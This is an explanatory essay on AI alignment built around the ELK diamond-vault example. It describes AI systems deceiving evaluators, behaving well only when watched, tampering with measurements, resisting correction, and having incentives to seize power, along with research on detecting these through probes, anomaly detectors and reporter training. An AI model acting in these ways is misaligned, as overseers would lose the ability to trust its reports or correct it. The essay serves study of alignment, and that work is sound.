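One reason is that the engineers' marks depend on what they notice. If they judge the staged night by its footage, the photograph gets 99 and training favours the camera agent. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn the errors as well. People's mistakes can't stop training from correcting a false belief about the lever, because the lever jams whatever anyone thinks.

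Marks also depend on behaviour, and different objectives can lead to the same behaviour. The camera agent might work out that the engineers retrain any AI that uses the photograph, and that retraining would lead to worse pictures in future. It would then fit the steel bar whenever it thought the engineers were watching, and get the same marks as the verdict agent. This could only happen with an agent that knew about its training and cared about the pictures it would produce later. For such an agent, a better understanding of the engineers makes the objective harder to correct.

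The marks also stop when training stops. An AI working in the vault still finds out when it is wrong about the lever, but it gets no comparable feedback on its objective unless somebody keeps checking what it does.

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that the asymmetry is reversed, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. He also points to reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. They are often small additions to the main model and get little training effort, yet they work well.

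Much of this concerns understanding, and the camera agent already understands everything the verdict agent does. It can judge every plan as the owner would without using that judgement to choose. Millidge himself says he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly from learned habits instead of explicit planning. His argument is stronger for a design where the same component predicts the owner's verdict and selects the plans.

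Such a design depends heavily on how the judge performs when the AI searches widely. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives top marks to one terrible plan in every 10,000. If the AI considers 100 plans at random, it has about a 1% chance of finding one of these. If it considers 100,000, it is almost certain to find one, and it will have no reason to prefer a good plan to it. Millidge accepts that an agent could find flaws like this if it optimised directly against a much less powerful reward model. He also suggests that the judge could treat any outcome it is uncertain about as bad. This would exclude many strange plans, but not one whose outcome the judge confidently mistakes for a safe diamond.

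## The view that human concepts make the right goal easier to set

An AI can understand what its owner wants without aiming at it, but the understanding may make it easier for engineers to give the AI that aim, just as a guard who already knows what a diamond is takes less time to brief. Several writers take this middle position. They think an AI's grasp of human concepts doesn't determine what it will do with them, but does improve the odds of a good outcome. A long public argument about how much it improves those odds began in 2023.

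### Barnett's question about GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to most moral questions and usually did what its users meant. Some people concluded that MIRI's researchers had overestimated how hard alignment is. The researchers replied that they had always expected AIs to understand people, and that the hard part was making AIs care. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett objected that this reply left out something MIRI used to say.

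Barnett distinguishes an AI that merely understands human values from one whose judgement people can consult. The first kind may know exactly which outcomes are good, but it could lie about them or stay silent. The second kind works like a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a verdict about as reliable as an ordinary person's. MIRI called the task of producing such a function the value identification problem, and Barnett collected passages in which its researchers described it as hard. In his paper on value learning, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the story from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He separated finding the right function from building a machine that reliably maximises it, and said that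 both involved critical work.

According to Barnett, GPT-4 is evidence that the first job is easier than MIRI had suggested. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he leaves the second job open. In the vault example, the engineers had no way to write V, the owner's informed verdict on a plan, in code. With a good enough language model, they could write one line that sends the model a description of the plan and asks for a score out of 100. They would still have to build a planner that chose plans by their scores.

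Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a person would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting something as complicated as human wishes into the AI's preferences. He compared getting those wishes into the AI's predictions to having smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help but wouldn't remove the reason nobody has built one. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting superintelligences to misunderstand people, and that his post had said so.

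Another participant then restated the disagreement in a way Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In this version, Yudkowsky argues that human values are a small target, so an AI won't come to care about them by chance, while Barnett argues that a very short message now picks them out, namely "call GPT and ask it what's good."

A critic objected that it takes an equally short message to tell an AI to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers. Engineers could have written that message decades ago, the critic said, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Barnett's supporters replied that the stranger would be a poor judge for practical reasons, being less clever than the AI, unaware of the context, and too slow to consult about every decision. They said a language model built into the AI could use the AI's own world model and follow each step of its reasoning.

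This reply addresses the friend's practical failings, since a built-in judge could score every plan the vault AI considers. But a wide search can still find the rare plans that the judge gets wrong, and something must still make the planner follow the score.

Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty in 2024, when he and Barnett argued again beneath his old essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He said that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist as something physical, such as a person pressing a button. He argued that an AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize it. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control. Like Millidge, he thinks that evaluating is usually easier than producing, and that people can use tools that aren't agents to help.

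The two sides also disagreed about what the broom example was meant to show. Someone who had helped with MIRI's write-ups of the example said it was meant to expose a gap in theory. Nobody could write a formal description of a powerful planner that would do something as simple-sounding as filling a cauldron without serious side effects. On this reading, the example wasn't a forecast that real machines would flood rooms, so GPT-4's good behaviour hardly bears on it. Bensinger conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about the separate problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its designers specify.

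### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter noticed that the two sides seemed to mean different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked about their values or what they would do in various situations. MIRI's researchers often meant something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for much longer. GPT-4 or a random person could supply the first. The commenter thought the second would require new moral ideas that are about as hard to come up with as new scientific ones, and that GPT-4 was far from being able to produce them.

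The difference matters in practice. An adviser in 1700 who accurately reported ordinary European opinion would have approved of things that most people now consider atrocities.

Barnett accepted that the full problem, as Yudkowsky imagined it, involves the second meaning. But Yudkowsky had also advised developers to build AIs for limited tasks before attempting one that acts on its own authority. For a limited task, the AI needs to know which ways of doing it people would find acceptable, and MIRI's circle had described even that as hard to communicate. Barnett seems to be right about limited tasks. An AI that designs a drug has to avoid poisoning the volunteers, and it can know that without a finished moral theory. But a judge good enough for this job may not be good enough for an AI that decides the future of humanity.

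About a year after the post, Barnett wrote that he had worded it too carelessly, and he restated one of his main points. He says that around 2015, many people who thought about AI safety expected designers to give an AI a goal, in code or in English, which it would pursue with rigid literalness. He considers this fear misguided for language models, because they usually carry out instructions as the user intended. His claim describes the models' behavior but doesn't explain it, and Yudkowsky's distinction between predictions and preferences is about the explanation.

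### The cost of a goal

Suppose engineers had to explain to a machine that knew nothing about diamonds, vaults or people what the owner means by keeping the diamond safe. They might need a 100-page rulebook. At 2,000 characters a page and about one bit per character after good compression, the message would be about 200,000 bits long.

Now suppose the machine already has a world model with a million concepts, including "the diamond is safe". The engineers can number the concepts and send the number for that one, which takes about 20 bits because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The message is 10,000 times shorter because it refers to a concept the machine has already learned.

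The length of a goal's description would matter a great deal if training favoured simple goals, so that each extra bit halved a goal's chances. A goal that takes 200,000 bits to describe would have practically no chance, while one that takes 20 bits would have about one chance in a million before training had given the AI any feedback. Feedback could easily overcome those odds, since 20 informative yes-or-no marks can be enough to pick one concept out of a million.

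But the world model also contains "what the evaluator approves". An AI that learns from the owner's marks has good reason to model her approval, and the number for that concept also takes about 20 bits, as does the number for "the picture looks good". A rich world model makes all of these goals easy to specify, so it doesn't make training more likely to select the one the engineers intended over the others.

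The labels needn't be exactly the same length. An efficient code gives shorter labels to concepts that come up often, so a concept the AI uses in one of every thousand predictions might need only ten bits. An AI that handles gems all day might have a short label for the diamond's safety, while one that mostly answers the owner's questions might have a short label for her opinion.

The choice also depends on the owner's marks. Suppose the AI trains on 1,000 nights, and on ten of them a photograph fools her. If she always marks according to what she believes, "what the owner approves" fits all 1,000 marks and "the diamond is safe" fits only 990. Training that fits the marks closely will favour "what the owner approves".

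Suppose instead that she marks carelessly, and one mark in five is the opposite of what she meant. On the ten nights when the two goals disagree, about eight marks will fit her approval and two will fit the diamond's safety. For a learner that weighs evidence by Bayes' rule, each mark shifts the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4 towards the goal it fits. The net shift is 4⁶ = 4,096 in favour of her approval, which would cancel out a 12-bit advantage in simplicity for the intended goal. If the photograph had fooled her only once, the shift would probably be a factor of four, and the intended goal could win with a label just three bits shorter. If the engineers can't prevent her from being fooled, their best hope is that it happens rarely and is hard to distinguish from random marking errors.

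Complexity may also matter less than both sides in the Barnett exchange assumed. One participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that if training picked goals by luck, a simple goal would be almost as hopeless to hit as a complicated one. A 50-bit goal, for instance, has about 10¹⁵ alternatives of the same length. Engineers also routinely get neural networks to compute very complicated functions, so he thought any remaining difficulty lay in making the right function serve as the AI's goal.

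### The pointers problem

A pointer is whatever links an AI's objective to a particular concept in its world model. The 20-bit number was an idealised pointer, because the engineers somehow knew which entry in the AI's world model was the owner's concept. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) asks what would make any entry the right one. He called this the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time, and thought that pointing to values was harder to understand than the values themselves.

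Wentworth represents a person as an agent with a causal model of the world. Her utility u depends on the model's variables X, most of which are latent, such as whether other people are happy. She chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)],

which is the utility she expects, according to her own model, if she does a. This expectation is only her estimate. She wants u itself to be high, and an AI that raised the estimate by hiding bad news would have failed her.

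One of his examples is an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some, a genocide is happening in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks those worlds as highly as the others. When a picture includes a news report about mass graves, she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she objects to genocide only when it is in the news.

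She could rank the AI's possible actions instead of the pictures. But she may not be able to predict what an action would lead to, or her model of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into her model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

Watching her behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. Her choices depend on her estimates, including mistaken ones, and reveal nothing about how she values things they can't affect. She may care about the happiness of strangers she will never meet without any of her actions showing it. Many different values would have led to the same behaviour, a difficulty that *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) discusses as the underdetermination problem. An AI that infers someone's values from her behaviour and then maximises them may therefore maximise the wrong thing.

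Some human variables may not correspond to anything real. If a man values the happiness of ghosts, an AI that plans with his model of the world will predict badly, but an AI that plans with a better model may have no variable for his values to depend on. Wentworth doesn't think most concepts are like this. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and examining one reveals something about others. His later work with Lorell on natural latents gives a condition under which the AI's variables determine the value of a person's variable. But engineers would still have to find those variables in the AI's world model.

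One critic thought the essay combined the question of whether a human concept has any counterpart in the AI's model with the separate problem of designing feedback that singles out a concept the AI is known to have. Wentworth replied that the second problem was part of what he meant, since it isn't enough for the right variables to exist if people can't point to them.

A later essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds that even a perfect model of a person wouldn't be enough if the AI used it to search for options that look good to her, since an option can look good without being good. If the vault AI searched for the plan that the owner would rate highest after a full briefing, it might find the plan with the most persuasive briefing.

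### Alignment by default

Three months before that essay on pointers, Wentworth had described how an AI might acquire the right goal without anyone solving the problem. *Alignment By Default* (2020) starts from a perfect molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people. The simulation predicts everything they do, so it contains all the information about their values, but nobody could use it as a goal without knowing which facts about the molecules amount to a value. Similarly, a simulation of a forest contains trees without having a single variable for a tree.

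Researchers have found something like a variable for a tree in real image networks, where a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because a tree is a natural abstraction. He expects "human" to be another, and thinks people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems that learn by prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

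He later raised his estimate to at least 85%, but for the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure about human values themselves. A learner might therefore have clear concepts of a diamond, a guard and an injury without having a single concept of how much each of them matters.

The next step is to train the system on data about what people want. This data is only a proxy for their values, which is normally a problem because the system can learn the proxy instead. Wentworth suggests that noisy data might help. If the system already has a simple model of human values, it can score well by using that model, and the data may be too noisy to show that modelling the data-collection process would score slightly better. The system would then use human values as a proxy for the data. The example of the sloppy marker from the vault shows how this could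 work.

The data has to be good enough to lead the system to human values but not good enough for it to learn how people collected the data. Wentworth says there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. He expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would expose the difference, though developers might find a better one by trying many and keeping the AIs that seem to behave well. Even if the system has a simple representation of human values, he gives this step a 10–20% chance. Multiplying that by his original 70% gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%. He thinks the chance of it working in the long term is perhaps half that.

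His main worry is that developers who keep whichever AI seems to do what they want may select one that is good at seeming to. The approach has no way to detect this, so they couldn't be sure whether it had worked. They would then be trusting that AI to help align its successors, and an AI that only looked good would design a successor that was better at looking good. Even so, he thinks success would be unusually valuable, because an AI that pursued a basically correct model of human values would try to pass those values on.

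Wentworth's estimate of ten per cent is too low to rely on, but it was for the case where nobody made a special effort. He thought that a way to find the representation of human values inside a trained network would improve the odds.

### Concepts that come before motives

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he thinks language models learn concepts such as honesty early. Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of human text, then train it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

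He doesn't describe in detail how early concepts would shape the model's motives, but the mechanism may be that a goal is easier to set when the model already has the concepts it involves. When developers reward an honest answer, training can strengthen whatever connects the model's existing concept of honesty to its choices. Without that concept, training would have to build one, or would produce only a set of habits that happened to result in honest answers. But the same could happen with the concept of pleasing a rater, which a model can also learn from human text. Learning human concepts early makes a model's motives more likely to involve them, but they could still be the wrong ones.

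Carlsmith also appeals to the success of simple training methods, which often produce models that behave well in situations their training didn't cover. He complains that people who worry about alignment count strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. This complaint is fair, because if a theory implies that bad behaviour is likely, every case where it doesn't appear should lower confidence in the theory at least a little.

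But Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, isn't confident that models have human-like motives. He thinks it's quite plausible that current systems' motives would seem strange to anyone who really understood how those systems make decisions, and that more powerful systems will be at least as strange. So he also asks whether strange motives would be fatal.

### How much error a goal can tolerate

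The answer may depend on the AI's goal. Suppose the vault AI's concept of a diamond is slightly wrong and includes convincing fakes. If its goal is to have as many diamonds as possible over the next thousand years, it may fill the vault with fakes and resist anyone who tries to stop it. If it is following the owner's instruction to buy one diamond today, it may come back with a fake, but it will return the stone if the owner tells it to. The same mistake does far more harm in the first case, because the AI optimises for the mistaken concept and has a reason to prevent correction.

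Carlsmith accepts that an AI that optimised extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term values could create a future with almost nothing of value in it, and that current methods aren't good enough to get such values exactly right. He replies that developers should be building AIs that follow instructions safely, which includes not resisting shutdown and not seizing power, rather than an AI they would trust to run the world. For this, an AI has to reject dangerous options in the situations it actually meets. He compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though it can misclassify specially constructed pictures that no person would get wrong.

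The motives he has in mind apply to actions rather than long-term results. An AI with a prohibition on lying refrains from any action that involves a lie, even if telling one lie now would prevent it from telling five later. An AI that tried to minimise the total number of lies would tell the first one. In the same way, an AI that follows instructions would accept an order to shut down, even though it can't follow any more instructions once it is off.

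Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better near-term target than one with perfect values, but they expect attempts to make AI correctable to fail. According to Carlsmith, they argue that training will leave an AI with a huge mix of complicated preferences that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. At least one of these is likely to be open-ended, meaning the AI could always satisfy it better with more matter and energy. An AI powerful enough to take control easily would then have a reason to do so.

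Carlsmith replies that one open-ended preference gives the AI some reason to seize power, but other motives might outweigh it. The AI may be content with what it can get by cooperating, averse to the methods a takeover would need, or afraid of what would happen if it failed. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI. That may be true of a vastly superhuman AI, but he is mainly interested in less powerful ones that could help with alignment research.

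Carlsmith takes another objection more seriously, known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, and a prohibition gets in the way. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take control without lying. Suppose its prohibitions have a 99% chance of blocking each route to power, independently of the others. With five routes, the chance that all of them are blocked is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. With 1,000, it is about one in 23,000. He therefore wants developers to restrict what an AI can do as well as shape its motives, and he is most optimistic about systems that don't yet have many routes.

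Yudkowsky has another reason to doubt that human concepts will help here. In the exchange with Barnett, he said he would want a superintelligence's values to have properties such as low impact on the world and not optimising too hard. He thinks people don't have values like these, so an AI wouldn't learn them from human text. Another commenter replied that people do discuss these ideas, and that accepting correction is mostly a more elaborate form of continuing to do what certain people say. Human text contains many examples of obedience, but fewer of someone far more capable than his superiors letting them change his goals, which is the case that matters most to Yudkowsky.

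### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect a modern language model to know what people mean and usually do it, so another example of a helpful answer does little to settle the dispute. They disagree about what happens when AIs become much more capable. Carlsmith hopes that AIs will keep following instructions safely in new situations, at least as well as they do now, until they can do a large share of the work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to stop doing so once it has real opportunities to escape human control. Unfortunately, their view is compatible with many years of good behaviour before that point.

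They also expect different kinds of misbehaviour. If human concepts structure an AI's motives, its failures should usually make sense in human terms, such as cheating to finish a task or deceiving people to prevent harm. If its motives are a mix of alien drives, it should eventually go to great lengths for something nobody would have thought of wanting. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that he had seen plenty of the first kind and no especially worrying cases of the second, but added that this could change fast.

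Yudkowsky and Soares think models already show signs of alien motives in how they respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. They treat this behaviour as a guide to how a smarter AI would act in a very different environment. Critics answer that there is no reason to expect an adversary to choose a superintelligent AI's inputs. But an AI that searches through enormous numbers of plans may come across equally strange cases without any adversary.

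The claim about early learning could be tested more directly. Engineers could train two networks, only one of which already had the intended concept, using the same marks. The marks would have to fit both the intended goal and the goal of winning the evaluator's approval. The engineers would then have to put the networks in situations where the two goals lead to different choices. If Carlsmith is right, the network that started with the concept should acquire the intended goal more often.

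## Whether an AI's answers report its beliefs or predict its evaluator's

The vault's owner can veto a plan that would replace her diamond with a photograph, but only if the AI answers her questions according to what it believes. An AI that models her concepts perfectly could instead tell her what she would have concluded on her own, which wouldn't help her when that conclusion would be wrong.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report such beliefs. The name comes from the 2021 report in which Christiano and colleagues introduced the vault.

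### Training a reporter

Christiano and colleagues divide the predictor's work into two stages. The predictor first works out what will happen in the vault, then turns this into footage. To get answers as well as footage, engineers attach a second output, called the reporter, to the first stage. The reporter receives a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and can draw on everything the predictor has worked out.

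The engineers can't grade answers to questions nobody can answer, so they train the reporter on easy cases. They let a weak AI operate the vault, with plans simple enough for people to follow. Some of these plans involve tampering with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People watch the footage and write down the right answers, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same ones. The engineers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI operates the vault with plans nobody can follow.

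This hope has some basis, since the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and reading off that information may be the most natural way to answer. To show how it could still fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the owner reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with probabilities describing how each depends on others. The predictor's net might include the voltage on a particular wire, while the owner's includes whether there is a thief in the vault. Real neural networks are much messier, but a good training method ought to work in this simple case too.

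Two very different reporters would get perfect scores in training. The direct translator looks up the predictor's variables and converts them into the owner's. The human simulator takes only the footage and the list of actions from the predictor, feeds them into a copy of the owner's net, and reports the net's answer.

On the night of the photograph, the predictor's variables put a 98% probability on the diamond being in a thief's bag. The direct translator therefore says that it is gone. The owner sees a perfect picture and a list of motor commands that mean nothing to her. Suppose she thinks that thieves come on one night in 1,000, that one theft in 100 would leave a perfect picture, and that 99% of quiet nights do. The chance of a theft, given the picture, is then

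0.001 × 0.01 / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00001.

The human simulator does the same calculation and says that the diamond is there.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a photograph | No | Yes |

Training contains only nights like those in the top two rows, so the marks can't separate the two reporters.

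The human simulator has a complete model of the owner's ontology, but it applies her concepts to the evidence she has, so it doesn't translate what the predictor knows into her terms.

### Why the simulator might be easier to learn

Any predictable mistake in the training answers would favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote those answers. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they think training could produce the simulator even if the answers were perfect.

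One reason is that predicting the owner's answers might be simpler than translating directly. Prediction needs the owner's entire model of the world, while the direct translator only needs to know how each of her concepts appears in the predictor. But the owner's model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, and the translation can get more complicated. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translator can define a person fairly easily. The definition gets longer if the predictor uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. They admit that the example is unrealistic and that physics has a limited number of layers. But translating from a large neural network may be complicated for other reasons.

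It is also uncertain whether the direct translator would be faster than the simulator. The translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the simulator has to reason through the owner's model for every question, so engineers could try to favour the translator by penalising slow reporters. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and almost every question requires the translator to check many of them, imitating one person could be faster.

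An AI that deals with people may also already have a simulator of them. A language model, for instance, learns to predict what people write long before anyone trains it to answer questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues worry that as such models become harder to understand, people won't be able to tell whether a model is explaining its own beliefs or predicting what a human would say.

These arguments don't show that training usually produces simulators, because each depends on how large or slow the two reporters would be, and nobody has measured this for a real predictor. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Christiano still thought in 2021 that there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting this standard existed.

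### Two remedies

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write down the right answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9 to fake the picture. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds that the operator used none of them, and concludes that the picture is real. A reporter that copies the observer now loses marks, while the direct translator answers correctly.

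But another bad reporter would still get a perfect score. It reasons with human concepts, as the observer does, but more thoroughly, and checks for all 100 flaws, so it catches every trick a human operator could play. If a stronger AI fakes the picture by exploiting an effect in the camera's transistors that no human knows about, the predictor forecasts the fake picture correctly, but the reporter finds none of the flaws it checks for and answers that the diamond is there.

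AI assistants could help people learn more physics and so write better answers. This would catch more tricks, but the reporter could still fail wherever the predictor's knowledge went beyond what those people had learned. Christiano and colleagues think this gap may persist because training a network to predict something can take far fewer resources than getting people to understand it.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it suspected better data would never be enough. It thought training would probably have to depend on the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers. The organisation reported that the contest drew 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes.

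One of the winners, Sam Marks, proposed that the reporter's answers should change smoothly. For example, a robber might make ten attempts to steal the diamond, each time raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond, and each time raising it twice as fast as before. The camera catches the screen moving on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so the direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone on each of the first nine attempts, but that it is safe on the tenth. Engineers could therefore look for pairs of nights on which the predictor's activations are nearly the same, and penalise the reporter if its answers are very different.

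This assumes that similar activations represent similar situations. If the predictor stores what it knows as something like a list of sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the list but can make it describe a very different situation in the vault. The penalty would then apply to the honest reporter too, perhaps more heavily than to the simulator. Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly might not help, because small changes in the world sometimes have large effects, as when a slightly harder throw gets a ball over a wall.

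These counterexamples show that the remedies aren't guaranteed to work. They are much weaker evidence that the remedies would fail in practice, which depends on how real networks store information. Marks's penalty, for example, could work well on a predictor whose activations do change smoothly with the position of the screen.

### What the 2026 theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem mathematically in June 2026. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. For example, a football referee who wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes may ignore an accurate report from them and make a wrong decision that is honest but not truthful.

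Honest answers and truthful answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. Friedl and colleagues derive this from Richens and Everitt's result that such an agent has learned an accurate causal model. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honest ones, but to give those rewards, someone has to know which answers are true.

In this model, an evaluator, which might be a person or an automated check, scores the agent's answers. The agent gets 1 point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's belief is called an evaluation simulator, a more general term for the human simulator. A "robustly capable" agent makes the best possible choice in every situation under consideration.

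They prove in Theorem 5.1 that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the answer most likely to be true differs from the one the evaluator is most likely to give.

Suppose the vault AI is 98% sure that the diamond is gone. If the owner is careless and gives the opposite of the right answer one time in five, she will say "gone" with probability

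0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 0.79.

The AI maximises its expected score by saying "gone", so it stays honest despite her carelessness. If a photograph in front of the camera fools her 95% of the time, the AI scores best by saying the diamond is there. Her errors are rarer in the first case, but the more important difference is that the AI can tell when the photograph will fool her.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because "robustly capable" is a demanding standard. In the earlier example, where photographs fool the owner on ten nights out of 1,000, an honest agent loses about ten points and so doesn't qualify. Training rarely produces a perfect scorer, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training would remove this last 1% of error or leave an honest agent unchanged. It does show that more training on the same marks can't fix the problem, because a dishonest agent gets the highest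 score.

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who is never wrong in training but would be wrong in some other situation. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an AI learns to judge whether computer code works from training examples that a human engineer has labeled, all correctly. Later the AI is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. It could predict whether the code works or predict what the engineer would say, and its training rewarded both equally. Under the theorem, if the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the one that predicts what the engineer would say.

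A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them. Most of the result follows from this condition, since developers who have no idea which of two agents they will get may get the bad one. The proof adds that the bad one always exists, however good the feedback was. Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as an impossibility for any training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but this goes a little further than the theorem. Two networks that behave the same way in training can differ in how easily training finds them. If engineers knew that this difference favoured direct translators, their method would no longer be indifferent, even though the feedback still depended only on behaviour.

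The theorem also doesn't show how likely training is to produce a human simulator. The same reasoning applies to an agent that is honest until some date after training ends and then answers every question with "Tuesday". Nobody expects training to produce that agent, but the marks alone can't rule it out. A human simulator is a much more plausible result, but the reasons are the arguments about simplicity and speed, which the theorem doesn't use.

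Friedl and colleagues also assume that there is no ontology mismatch, which leaves open what an honest answer would be for a belief with no human counterpart. The assumption makes their result more striking in one way, because training may still produce a simulator even though the agent only has to state the value of a variable it already has to translate. But it also removes the main reason to think that simulators are simpler than translators.

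Economists have ways to reward honesty. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to her. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer hands over the object. But the vault's owner wants an AI that keeps giving honest answers after training, when nobody checks them or offers a reward. She could get more assurance if engineers examined how the AI produces its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to give feedback in training, which their theorems don't rule out.

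### Finding the truth in a model that says something else

Researchers began testing whether they could find such knowledge inside language models before anyone had proved these theorems. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when the name was "Bob". They trained each of eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

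Bob's mistakes followed rules. When checking addition, he accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so he would call 25 + 13 = 48 true and 25 + 13 = 38 false. When judging whether one sentence implied another, he checked only for words like "not" and "never".

The researchers then trained probes, simple tools that read information from a model's activations. They trained them only on Alice's easiest questions, such as sums with small numbers, and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe trained this way could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. These are the same for Alice, who always gives the correct answer, but they can differ for Bob, so testing on his questions can show which one the probe learned.

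They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of this gap, scoring a little under 0.8. So the probes mostly detected the truth even when the model was about to say something false. The same method recovered only 40% of the gap on science questions.

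Labels mattered a lot. Some methods look for truth without them, for example by searching for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. The best-known of these methods recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when they trained it on all the examples, including Bob's. An owner who didn't know which of her AI's answers to trust would be closer to the second situation.

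The team also built an anomaly detector, which learned the model's normal activations on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95 on the same scale. A warning from such a detector would be enough to make the owner check the vault, though it wouldn't reveal the right answer.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment is easier than the vault in an important way. Mallen and colleagues needed questions with known answers to score the probes, and a competent person could work out even the hardest sums. The experiment can therefore distinguish a probe that detects the truth from one that detects what the model says, but not from one that detects what a careful person would believe.

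### Fake diamonds in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that distinction. It introduced four datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success when the real outcome is a failure. In one, the vault is a few lines of Python code and the diamond is an object in a list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some commands, and the code then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description of its contents includes the word "Diamond".

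In one example, the protector adds a hard rock to the vault and rewrites the code that reports its shine and contents. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

The researchers started with a model that could accurately predict the measurements, including the false ones, and tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. They had 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, which included false measurements that weren't labeled as false. The diamond was gone in a fifth of the untrusted examples where all three measurements were positive.

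A detector that learned "all three measurements are positive" would fit every trusted example and mistake every fake for the real thing. The task was easy when the researchers trained the model on the true answers, so the difficulty was getting it to learn the right distinction without them. Their techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the four sets but fell short of the best possible performance. Even with thousands of trusted examples in a toy vault, models didn't reliably learn to detect the diamond rather than the evidence for it.

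But the researchers wrote the tampering into the code themselves. No AI had searched for a way to fool the measurements, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to detect the tricks such a search might find.

### Asking another model

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced activation oracles, language models trained to explain the activations of other models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes them as decoders and proposes training a second personality inside the model itself instead. This personality has direct access to the model's internal states and is supposed to report what the main one leaves out. To support this approach, the paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

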